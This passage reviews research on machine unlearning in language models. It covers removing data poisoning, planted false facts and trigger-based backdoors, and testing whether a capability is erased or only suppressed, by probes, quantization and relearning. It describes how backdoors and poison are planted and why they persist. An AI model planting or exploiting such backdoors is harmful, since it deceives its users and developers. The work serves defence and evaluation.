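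The targeted attack gives less evidence because it worked on only about 29 of 100 randomly chosen pictures, leaving nothing to unlearn in the rest. Gradient ascent was somewhat effective where the attack had worked, but it always reduced the classifier's accuracy by well over 10 per cent.

On GPT-2, SCRUB, noisy training and retraining of the last layers all reduced the Gaussian trace, although noisy training lowered accuracy on film reviews by roughly 10 per cent. None of the methods tried on the backdoor removed it, including noisy training and retraining of the last layers. In the backdoor experiment, the model had to write its verdict as the next token, out of 50,257, rather than choose between two labels as in the noise experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining the last layers from scratch ruined the model's ability to generate text. Gradient ascent, which had helped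 on images, did not bring a similar improvement on GPT-2.

This is a small, old model with a narrow task. Only 58 test reviews contained the trigger word, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points. The results are good evidence that a method's success on images is a poor guide to its success on language, but weak evidence about current chatbots.

These results also differ from earlier ones for SSD. Schoepf and colleagues had improved on SSD to remove backdoors from image classifiers when only some of the poison was known. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not make SSD work with any settings they tried, even when all the poison was known, and they attribute the difference to their own attacks being harder to undo. *MUBox* (2025), another evaluation on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, likewise found that success at removing known poison varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

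### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning can fail to remove poison. First, removing poison requires a larger change in the parameters than removing the same number of random clean examples, and a method with a small computing budget may not be able to make a change that large. Second, if the gradient on clean data is nearly perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison, each step of training on that data does almost nothing to undo it. They conclude that a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

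They tested the first idea with logistic regression on features from ResNet-18 and the second with linear regression, but tested neither on GPT-2. The regression models have a single best solution, which makes the distances easy to measure. The idea about direction has some support from language models, since Sun and colleagues found that training on absurd claims changed the parameters in almost entirely different directions from ordinary training.

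Neither explanation covers all the results. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB use the poisoned examples, but they failed too. Continued training uses only clean examples, yet it recovered most of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison. It may have produced a good model without undoing the particular changes the poison caused.

The paper finds some signs that unlearning can remove poisoned data efficiently, but concludes that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

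### Whether the true facts come back

When unlearning stops a model from giving a planted false answer, the model may return to the true answer or give another false one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested which happens. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as where Nelson Mandela was born, and replaced many with plausible falsehoods. They used GPT-4 to write 3,000 passages that repeated each falsehood about 60 times. They then trained Llama-3 8B on the passages and applied three unlearning methods, none of which received the correct facts.

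The three methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and KL. KL maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on the forget set and those of the corrupted model. All three methods also trained the model on general web text as a retain set.

Each passage combined five false facts about one person with up to five true facts about unrelated things, such as countries. The clean model answered 65.84 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the corrupted model and the three unlearned models. In the last column, the forget set for KL contained only the false facts.

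| Unrelated facts per passage | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO | KL, false facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% | – |
| 1 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 45.16% | 64.92% | 61.46% |
| 3 | 50.36% | 34.85% | 47.52% | 63.95% | 60.77% |
| 5 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% | 58.74% |

NPO restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent left the model less accurate than it had been after training on the false facts. In the test with four unrelated facts per passage, Rezaei and colleagues tracked the questions that the clean model had answered correctly and the corrupted one had not. NPO restored the correct answer in 73 per cent of these cases, KL in 39 per cent and gradient ascent in 21 per cent. Gradient ascent usually removed the planted answer, but in 66 per cent of cases the model then gave a new wrong one. It also made the model get 32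 per cent of the questions wrong that it had still answered correctly after the corruption, compared with 4 per cent for NPO.

These figures also show that NPO did not quite return the model to its earlier state. The model's overall accuracy with these passages was 63.41 per cent, but the correct answers that NPO restored or preserved account for less than 59 points of that. The rest must come from questions that the clean model had got wrong. Those gains are welcome, but they mean that two models with similar overall accuracy can get different questions right.

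The methods' results probably differ because of when each method stops lowering the probability of the false answer. Training on the passages seems to have made the false answer more likely than the true one without erasing the true one. By the time NPO's effect on the false answer fades, the true answer is often the most likely one left. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the false answer's probability, and measurements by Rezaei and colleagues show that it spreads probability over other plausible answers. Gradient ascent also makes the ordinary words and true facts in each passage less likely, which would explain why it and KL did better when the forget set contained only false facts.

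NPO's success thus depends on the true answer still being in the model. Rezaei and colleagues found that the types of facts the clean model knew well, such as people's citizenship, usually came back, while causes of death and awards mostly did not. Recovering the true answer also doesn't show that the false association is gone, because the true answer can reappear as soon as the false one becomes less likely.

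The experiment also favours unlearning because Rezaei and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional parameters on top of the original ones, for both the corruption and the unlearning. An exact repair was always possible because the second addition only had to cancel the first. A falsehood that a model learned during pretraining may be much harder to separate from everything else it learned.

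None of the three methods repaired a broader kind of damage. Rezaei and colleagues inserted the names of five of the famous people into Wikipedia passages about others, so that a passage about some John, for example, became one about Mandela. Accuracy on the five fell from 67.28 to 30.86 per cent, and was between 28 and 33 per cent after each method was applied.

### Summarisation models that largely recover

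In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report much better results from gradient ascent. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of models that summarise documents, at a rate of 10 per cent in most comparisons. The poisoned summaries reversed the tone of the document, added abuse, changed a fact or gave a biased picture of some social group. The poisoning used no trigger, so the models misbehaved on ordinary documents.

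Their defence has three steps:

1. It estimates every training example's influence on a set of clean documents and keeps the top fifth as suspects.
2. It runs classifiers on the suspects, for instance to find a negative summary of a positive document, and flags those that fail a check.
3. It applies gradient ascent to the flagged examples for at most 50 steps, at a tenth of the step size used in fine-tuning. It stops and goes back to an earlier checkpoint if the quality of normal summaries falls by more than 5 per cent.

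The reported detection precision over nine models and six datasets was 92.6 per cent, and behavioural recovery was 85.3 per cent. The quality of normal summaries hardly changed. ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference, fell by 0.004. Poisoned models had also begun to copy sentences from the document instead of paraphrasing, and unlearning largely reversed this. The early stop and small steps probably explain why gradient ascent did not ruin these models as it has ruined others.

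The detection figures are less reliable than they appear. The precisions listed for the individual models average 90.9 per cent, not 92.6. For BART-Large, the top fifth contained 86 per cent of the examples with reversed tone, yet the stated recall after the classifiers is 93 per cent. The classifiers can only remove suspects, so the recall presumably refers to the poison among the suspects. If so, the defence found about 80 per cent of the reversed-tone examples for this model, and 60 per cent of the poison in the worst combination of model and attack.

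A poisoning rate of 10 per cent also makes detection much easier. If the top-ranked fifth of the data contains 80 per cent of the poison, 40 per cent of that fifth is poisoned, even before a classifier filters it. If only 250 documents in 10 million were poisoned, the same ranking would leave just one poisoned document in every 10,000 in the top fifth.

### Why the results differ

| | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Rezaei and colleagues | Thota and Nilizadeh |
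|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Full training for images, fine-tuning for GPT-2 | Further training of a finished model | Fine-tuning |
| Share of poison | 1.4 to 2.5% | All of the added passages | Mostly 10% |
| Forget set | All the poison | All the poison, or only its false facts | Examples that the detector flags |
| Success means | Matching a retrained model | Answering as accurately as the clean model | No sign of the attack in new summaries |

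Much of the contrast between the first and last studies comes from how they define success. Thota and Nilizadeh count a poisoned example as recovered if the model no longer shows the corresponding behaviour on new documents, and they list retraining at 100 per cent. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether a method matches retraining, so by their standard a recovery of 85.3 per cent would be a failure. The 100 per cent figure looks more like a definition than a measurement, because Thota and Nilizadeh removed only the poison that the detector had found before retraining, and a model trained on the remaining data would probably still misbehave now and then.

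The classifiers used to test whether a model has recovered include the ones used to select the examples to unlearn. If the sentiment classifier missed a poisoned summary, that summary would stay out of the forget set, and similar summaries from the model after unlearning would also be classified as harmless.

Computation explains another part of the difference. In the main comparison, gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so ascent needed nearly 80 per cent of the retraining time, far above the 10 per cent that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed. Estimating influence took another 14 minutes, which made the whole defence slower than retraining once. For the larger models, estimating influence took about three hours, but each unlearning run took only about eight minutes, compared with several hours for retraining. Their recovery rates were only slightly lower, so the long running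 time allowed for unlearning can't be the whole explanation. Attackers can also target the time saved by unlearning. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how deletion requests and forget sets can be abused, for example to make unlearning take as much computation as retraining.

The training stage explains less than one might expect, because GPT-2 was also poisoned during fine-tuning. The effect of the share of poisoned data is harder to judge. A larger share gives the unlearning method more examples to work with but also trains the model more thoroughly in the behaviour. Results were similar across the poisoning rates tested within each study.

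The kind of behaviour probably matters more. A summariser that reverses the tone of documents does so in ordinary use, and every poisoned example teaches it the same behaviour. Unlearning that behaviour can also improve its summaries of new documents. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, so a method that works on general behaviour may not remove it.

Gradient ascent, stopped early, therefore seems worth trying for a developer with a small fine-tuning set and a visible fault, although retraining may be just as quick. On this evidence, NPO is the better choice for false facts.

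### Backdoors whose trigger nobody knows

All of these methods require the developer to know at least some of the poison, but a developer who suspects a backdoor often has neither the poisoned documents nor the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others.

The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model contained up to eight backdoors of four types. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words.

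A backdoor was removed by training the model on ordinary web text with the three-word trigger inserted into 1 per cent of the passages. The text after the trigger was left unchanged, so the model learned to ignore it. The training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 passages, so it needed only about 200 passages with the trigger.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. A control run on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so the suppression was not simply forgetting. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability did not fall.

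The fixed sentences were the main exception. They survived the removal of other types of backdoor almost completely, and removing one of them did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. If so, unlearning may work less well against planted falsehoods, since an attacker who wants a model to repeat a particular lie after a trigger needs something close to a fixed sentence.

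The Gaperon models are the most realistic test, because their developers inserted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either one also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, made both the French and German backdoors less successful. A defender can therefore weaken a backdoor inserted during pretraining by adding and then removing another.

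To explain when this happens, they measured how much each removal changed the model's internal activations. For every component of the model, they computed the average distance $\bar d$ between its activations before and after the removal, on texts that contain the trigger of interest. They then compared two removals $i$ and $j$ by adding up the differences over all components:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

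If removing one backdoor shifts two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and removing another shifts them by 0.4 and 0.3, the distance between the two removals is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals caused similar shifts. The average rank correlation between this distance and the other backdoor's remaining success was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Qwen and Llama models, and 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model.

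The correlation explains less than it seems to. The measure compares only the size of the shifts, so two removals could move a component equally far in opposite directions and still count as identical. Two models that have stopped reacting to a trigger should also have similar activations, whatever made them stop. A defender can't compute the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires having already removed it.

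Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which a developer plants backdoors and later removes them so that an attacker's backdoors are removed too. They warn that all their triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. A trigger made of common words, or one that depends on the meaning of a question, might still work.

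*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but does not require planting a trigger. The method trains the suspect model on additional harmless data and then makes it unlearn that data, while training on ordinary examples throughout. The paper reports that the success rate of the original backdoors falls to about 1 per cent, with accuracy on clean inputs of about 99 per cent. The backdoors in its examples produce short fixed statements, such as a false report that a chief executive has resigned, which are close to the type that survived in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The *BackFlush* experiments used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and the training on ordinary examples may have helped, but the disagreement between the two sets of results is a good reason to test fixed statements separately.

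*BackFlush* also tests whether a model contains a backdoor. The test is based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily, so it starts with a lower loss on invented pairs of triggers and responses. This loss is compared with that of a clean model, but a developer who downloaded the suspect model may not have a clean one.

Such broad methods can also remove behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Some companies mark their models with a secret phrase that produces a particular response, so that they can prove ownership. This mark works like a backdoor. When Rachapudi and colleagues used gradient ascent for unlearning, it removed both the backdoors and the mark. They report that the mark survived when they switched to a gentler method that rotates the model's embeddings.

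## Testing whether a capability is gone or only suppressed

When a model stops giving bad answers after unlearning, its ability to produce them may be gone or only suppressed. A toy model with two possible next tokens, one abusive and one harmless, shows how an ability can stay in the weights without appearing in the output.

Suppose that one hidden activation, $a$, is 1 in abusive contexts, such as halfway through an insult, and 0 in all others. The abusive token gets a score of $3a$ and the harmless token a score of 0. The probability of the abusive token is then

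$$p = \frac{e^{3a}}{e^{3a} + e^{0}},$$

which is 95 per cent in an abusive context. If unlearning changes the weight from 3 to −3, the probability drops to 5 per cent. In harmless contexts $a$ is 0, so both tokens have a probability of 50 per cent before and after, and a check of normal behaviour finds no damage. Yet the activation still marks every abusive context perfectly, and changing one weight back restores the abuse.

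If the capability were removed, the activation would be the same in both kinds of context, for instance always 0. The table compares the three versions. The last column gives the probability in abusive contexts after four steps of ordinary training on an abusive example, with a step size of 1.

| Version | Abusive token, abusive contexts | Abusive token, harmless contexts | Activation marks abuse | After four training steps |
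|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weight 3 | 95% | 50% | Yes | – |
| Suppressed, weight −3 | 5% | 50% | Yes | 55% |
| Removed, activation always 0 | 50% | 50% | No | 50% |

Each training step adds $(1 - p)\,a$ to the weight. In the suppressed version, $a$ is 1 and the weight rises quickly. In the version with the activation removed, $a$ is 0 and the weight does not change, so training would first have to rebuild the activation in earlier layers. But the suppressed version would score better on a toxicity test, with 5 per cent abuse against 50 per cent for the version with the activation removed.

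### What preference training left in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in a real model, GPT-2 Medium. They examined the blocks in each layer that add a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden activation $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each vector $v_i$ makes certain tokens more likely. The factor $\sigma(x \cdot k_i)$ sets how strongly it does so, and is large only when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$.

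To find the vectors that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on most of a set of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the rest. They then picked the 128 vectors closest to the probe's direction. One promoted words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and another "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting a single vector that promoted swear words from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. The vectors therefore help to cause abusive output.

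Lee and colleagues next trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. But the toxic vectors were practically unchanged, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

The model had become less toxic because it activated these vectors less often. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted $x$ away from the directions that activate the toxic vectors. Much of the shift came from units that were inactive on the toxic prompts. In GPT-2 an inactive unit still has a slightly negative output, so moving its vector one way pushes $x$ the other way. If 10,000 such units each have an output of −0.1, and training moves each of their vectors by 0.001 in the same direction, $x$ shifts by 1 in the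 opposite direction. No single weight has to change much, which may be why the rest of the model's behaviour changes so little.

A small change to the weights, without further training, then raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original value. This is the strongest evidence in the study. The cosine similarities alone would be weak evidence, because a short fine-tuning run usually changes the parameters only slightly, regardless of what the model learns.

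DPO is not an unlearning method, and GPT-2 Medium is a small model from 2019. However, Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because preference training penalises a model for departing from its original predictions. The full method of Yao and colleagues and REPO, the representation-erasing method of Sepahvand and colleagues, both include a similar penalty on normal text, so they may also tend to work around toxic vectors instead of changing them.

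Lee and colleagues tested toxicity, but most other research on this question has tested facts, such as dates, news stories and the lives of invented authors. The methods used for facts also work for testing abusive outputs, but the percentages may not carry over.

### Unseen and reworded prompts

The easiest test is to phrase the request differently. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, UGBench, and uses it to test 13 unlearning methods on language models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. For a model that has unlearned that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the benchmark includes questions that call Charles by another name, reverse the relation by asking for William's father, or add a step by asking for the birthday of Charles's son.

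Wang and colleagues found that the methods typically erased the exact wording in the forget set but left paraphrased and related information intact. Their own method, PermU, adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, measures how the model's predictions change, and then trains the model so that answers that depended on the name become less likely. They report that PermU improved unlearning by up to 50 per cent and its generalisation by up to 44 per cent. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) also test their method with reworded questions and with prompts meant to extract the answer. They report that it makes the forgotten material harder to recover. Both studies tested only facts and other knowledge.

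A reworded question is informative only if the original model could answer it. Models can often answer a question about a fact in one direction but not in reverse, so a wrong answer to the reversed question may have nothing to do with unlearning. Tests for abuse should vary the kind of text as well as the wording, because a model that refuses a direct request for an insult may still write one in a football chant or a film script.

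Testing one answer per prompt is also not enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TOFU's questions about invented authors. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), the score for correct answers fell from 26.7 to 18.6. When the researchers instead took the best of 64 random answers to each question, the score fell only from 84.3 to 75.9. Unlearning had made the right answer rarer, but it was still usually among the 64. An answer that appears in only 2 per cent of attempts has a 73 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 64. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, and testing a model not trained on the invented authors would show how many. Still, a popular chatbot answers far more than 64 people, so a developer should estimate how often abuse appears over many attempts.

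Passing a test on unseen and reworded prompts shows that the change extends beyond the recorded examples. It can't show that the capability is gone, because the suppressed two-token model gives the same low probability no matter how often it is prompted or how the prompts are worded.

### Other languages

Unlearning English data may not change what a model writes in German. Suppose the two-token model has a third token, a German insult, also with a score of $3a$. In an abusive context, the two insults together have a 98 per cent probability. If unlearning changes only the English weight to −3, the probability of the German insult alone rises to 95 per cent. In a real model, the surrounding English text would make a German word unlikely, so the fault would appear only when somebody wrote in German.

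Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention queries in other languages as one of the harder tests that Liu and colleagues proposed. But Deeb and Roger, Wang and colleagues, and Reisizadeh and colleagues all used English data, so their results don't show how often unlearning fails to carry over to other languages.

If a model passes toxicity tests in several unrelated languages, unlearning probably changed something the languages share within the model, rather than a list of English words. The shared part could still be a mechanism that suppresses abuse in every language. A low toxicity score may also mean that the model writes the language badly or that the classifier can't reliably detect toxicity in it, so the original model needs the same test, preferably with native speakers as judges.

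### Comparison with a model that never learned it

Retraining a model without the data to be forgotten shows how it would score if it had never learned that data, and this score is often above the lowest possible. Lu and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B without the data on some of TOFU's fictional authors and measured the probability it assigned to correct answers about them. The probabilities varied widely because only some answers were easy to guess from the remaining data.

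In one example, the question is which book by an invented author most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The retrained model names a plausible book that doesn't exist, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A model ruined by unlearning repeats the word "keen". If outputs are judged by how far they move from what the original model would have written, the repeated word scores better, although the retrained model's answer is by definition the right result.

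Deeb and Roger define the removal of a single fact in a way that captures the same idea. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact completely if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned model should not be predictably different. This applies only to facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the data. It also rules out a model that has learned to avoid "1948", since the avoidance gives the answer away.

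If an unlearned model matches a retrained model on the tested prompts, including in the kinds of mistakes it makes, that is good evidence that a deletion request has been met. However, the two models can still differ internally, and the retrained model may itself have been trained on poisoned data that nobody found.

Most large models have no version retrained without the unwanted text to compare against. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, call this the lack of a true oracle for what a model knows. Like many others, they use invented subjects instead, which can't have appeared in any model's earlier training data. This doesn't work for abuse, because any large sample of the web contains plenty of it. A developer could train two small models, one with the abusive text and one without, then apply the unlearning method to the first. Comparing the result with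 the second would show whether the method can work at that scale, but not whether it has worked on the product.

### Probes on hidden activations

Tests on hidden activations can expose the suppressed two-token model, because they measure $a$ directly. Reisizadeh and colleagues show mathematically why low scores on the output guarantee nothing about the activations. Let $R$ be the final hidden activation, and let the scores of all the tokens be $WR + b$, where $W$ and $b$ belong to the output layer. Suppose moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores, so the output doesn't reveal any information the model stores along $v$.

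In the two-token model, this would happen if unlearning left the abusive token's weight at 3 and raised the harmless token's weight from 0 to 3. Both tokens would then score $3a$ and always have a probability of 50 per cent, just as in the version with the activation removed. The activation would still mark abuse perfectly.

The theorem makes this quantitative. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for that content, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random noise along $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly a step along $v$ changes the tokens' scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, the information in the activation is at least

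$$I(S; R) \geq \frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

while the information in the next token $Z$, given the preceding text $C$, is at most

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a normally distributed quantity. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 15, the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then the activation carries at least 2 bits about the content and the output carries at most about 0.002 bits.

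This proves that outputs and activations can diverge, but not that any particular unlearning method causes them to. The first bound is also uninformative for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a context is abusive, because the entropy power of a quantity with only two values is zero.

#### How much probes recover

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that had unlearned invented biographies, news stories or dangerous biological knowledge. They trained a new output layer on the hidden activations at each layer of the unlearned model, using 80 per cent of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. This probe generates answers, whereas an ordinary probe sorts activations into categories.

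For most methods, the probes recovered more information from the middle or late layers than appeared in the models' own answers. For example, when asked what year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after NPO, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. Representation misdirection (RMU) had done well when earlier researchers tested it with simpler probes on multiple-choice questions, but the probes that write answers recovered a good deal from models treated with it.

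A linear probe can fail to find information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger add that probes examine activations, so they may miss information that remains in the weights but isn't activated by the prompt. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe found nothing at these layers and on these prompts.

A probe may succeed by finding information that the model doesn't use. Because a probe is trained, it can learn to combine faint signals that the model's later layers ignore. It can also learn some of the answers from its training examples. The forget set for the invented biographies has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so unless the split kept authors apart, the probe trained on other questions about the authors it was tested on. Only 20 of the news test's 100 questions were left for testing the probe, so each one counts for five percentage points. Training the same kind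 of probe on a model that had never read the material would show how much of the score comes from the probe.

A developer can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues did this by subtracting a toxic vector, and toxicity fell. In the two-token model with both weights at 3, changing $a$ would have no effect on the output, so the information would be present but unused. The information would still be a risk if somebody could retrain the output layer.

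Probes for toxicity also need a different standard from probes for a private fact, because they will succeed on any model that can still moderate posts. A successful probe shows that unlearning did not remove everything related to abuse, but it is not a reason to reject the model.

#### Measuring ignorance without training a probe

Peleg and colleagues tried to detect hidden knowledge from the geometry of the activations alone. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the name with an unknown one, and subtract the second activation from the first. If the model knows the subject, they expect the differences for many questions to point in a similar direction. If it doesn't, they expect them to scatter. One of their measures divides the questions into ten groups, computes each group's average direction $d_i$, and takes

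$$1 - \text{the mean of } \cos^2(d_i, d_j) \text{ over all pairs of groups}.$$

If all the directions are 30 degrees apart, the result is 0.25, and if they are perpendicular, it is 1.

Peleg and colleagues found that the measure was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors on each of ten models, by a large margin of 0.69 on average. They chose the layer that best separated the two for each model, but they also found the difference at a fixed depth, four fifths of the way through the model.

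The results after unlearning are much weaker. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. The best geometric measures had rank correlations of about 0.45 to 0.51 with the amount recovered, which accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of the variation in rank. More scatter was associated with less recovery in one of the tests but with more recovery in two others. Peleg and colleagues describe the geometry as a less demanding substitute for recovery tests, but a developer who measures high scatter can't tell whether it is a good or bad sign without knowing which kind of recovery to expect.

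One of their cases is still a useful warning, because gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones to 0.000 but hardly changed the geometry. Their method would probably be difficult to apply to toxicity. An insult has no equivalent of Harry Potter's name to replace while leaving the rest of the question unchanged, and Atil and colleagues have found that signs of abuse are spread over many layers.

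### Reduced numerical precision

Many people compress a model before running it so that it needs less memory. They round each weight to one of a few allowed values, for example the 16 that 4 bits can represent. This rounding, called quantization, can undo unlearning that changed the weights very little. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, both versions round to 0.4.

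The test is to compress the unlearned model in the usual formats and repeat the earlier tests of its outputs. The compressed original model should get the same tests, because compression can weaken a model in general, and a weaker model might give fewer bad answers for that reason alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the problem of unlearning failing under quantization in a 2024 paper. Reisizadeh and colleagues include SURE, the method from that paper, in their comparison, but they don't report results for any of the methods after compression.

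Lee and colleagues found that preference training changed GPT-2's weights only slightly, which suggests that its effects might be vulnerable to rounding. But if a weight is close to the border between two allowed values, a slight change may push it across, and rounding then moves it by a whole step. If training has slightly shifted many thousands of weights, enough of them may cross a border to preserve part of the combined effect.

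Passing this test shows that the improvement survives a change users often make for other reasons, but it doesn't show that the capability has been removed. The suppressed two-token model passes easily, since no sensible rounding would turn −3 into 3, yet it would fail a probe. The order of these tests by strength is therefore only approximate.

### Relearning

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how fast the old behaviour comes back. If most of the mechanism behind the behaviour is still in the model, a few examples should be enough to restore it, as in the two-token model. The main objection is that the training may teach the behaviour afresh, so repeating a fact from the training examples doesn't show that the model had retained it.

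Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They divide the unlearned facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They train the unlearned model on $T$ and then ask it only about $V$. If it then answers correctly, the answers must have been in its weights, because it can't have learned them from $T$.

They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for the questions. The facts were the years of events in the 20th century, exam knowledge from distant subjects, and knowledge related to weapons. They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. All three had to keep at least 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on other material. The result is a recovery rate,

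$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

Recovery of knowledge from pretraining was at least 88 per cent with every method. Much stronger unlearning made little difference. In one series of runs with RMU, the model still recovered most of the dates after unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material to 25 per cent.

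The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 57 per cent. That is 80 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge had still stayed.

Deeb and Roger also tested birthdays of invented people, which they had first taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent with a retain set and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU. As a control, they took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on $V$, which would be a recovery rate of about 32 per cent if the original model got nearly all the answers right. Gradient ascent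 and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have removed most of what fine-tuning had added.

This result matters for anyone who tests unlearning on invented facts, as many benchmarks do, because a method may remove a recently added fact but fail on one the model learned in pretraining. It is also encouraging for developers whose problem began with a small fine-tuning set. But Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset and leave open how far the difference extends.

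To check that the test can detect hidden facts, they built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and training on other suppressed birthdays raised it to 83 per cent.

Even so, passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some of them might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, and Deeb and Roger say that it doesn't cover general abilities such as writing code. The same must be true of abuse, because a model trained on insults about one group will probably become ruder about others, whether or not it had the ability before.

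#### When the test teaches the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a more common kind of relearning test, without a control model that had never been trained on the material. They trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then scored how closely the models reproduced memorised news articles when continuing them. Higher scores mean closer copying.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
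|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | – |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM, NPO made more resistant to relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

NPO looks almost perfect before relearning, but afterwards it recovers about three quarters of the original model's score (41.5 against 56.3). SimNPO reaches 78.9, far above the original, so relearning must have taught the model some of the text rather than only uncovering it. Part of NPO's score may have the same explanation, so a control is necessary. The differences between methods are still informative because all of them had the same training.

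PARS is the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. It adds their probes to the training, much as REPO does with its discriminator. The probes learn to recover the unwanted text from several layers, while the model learns to make that difficult. Its training loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{n} L_{\mathrm{probe}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{probe}}$ is the combined loss of the best probes at $n$ layers. A larger probe loss means that less is recoverable, so the model tries to increase it. This took about two hours longer than NPO in their experiments.

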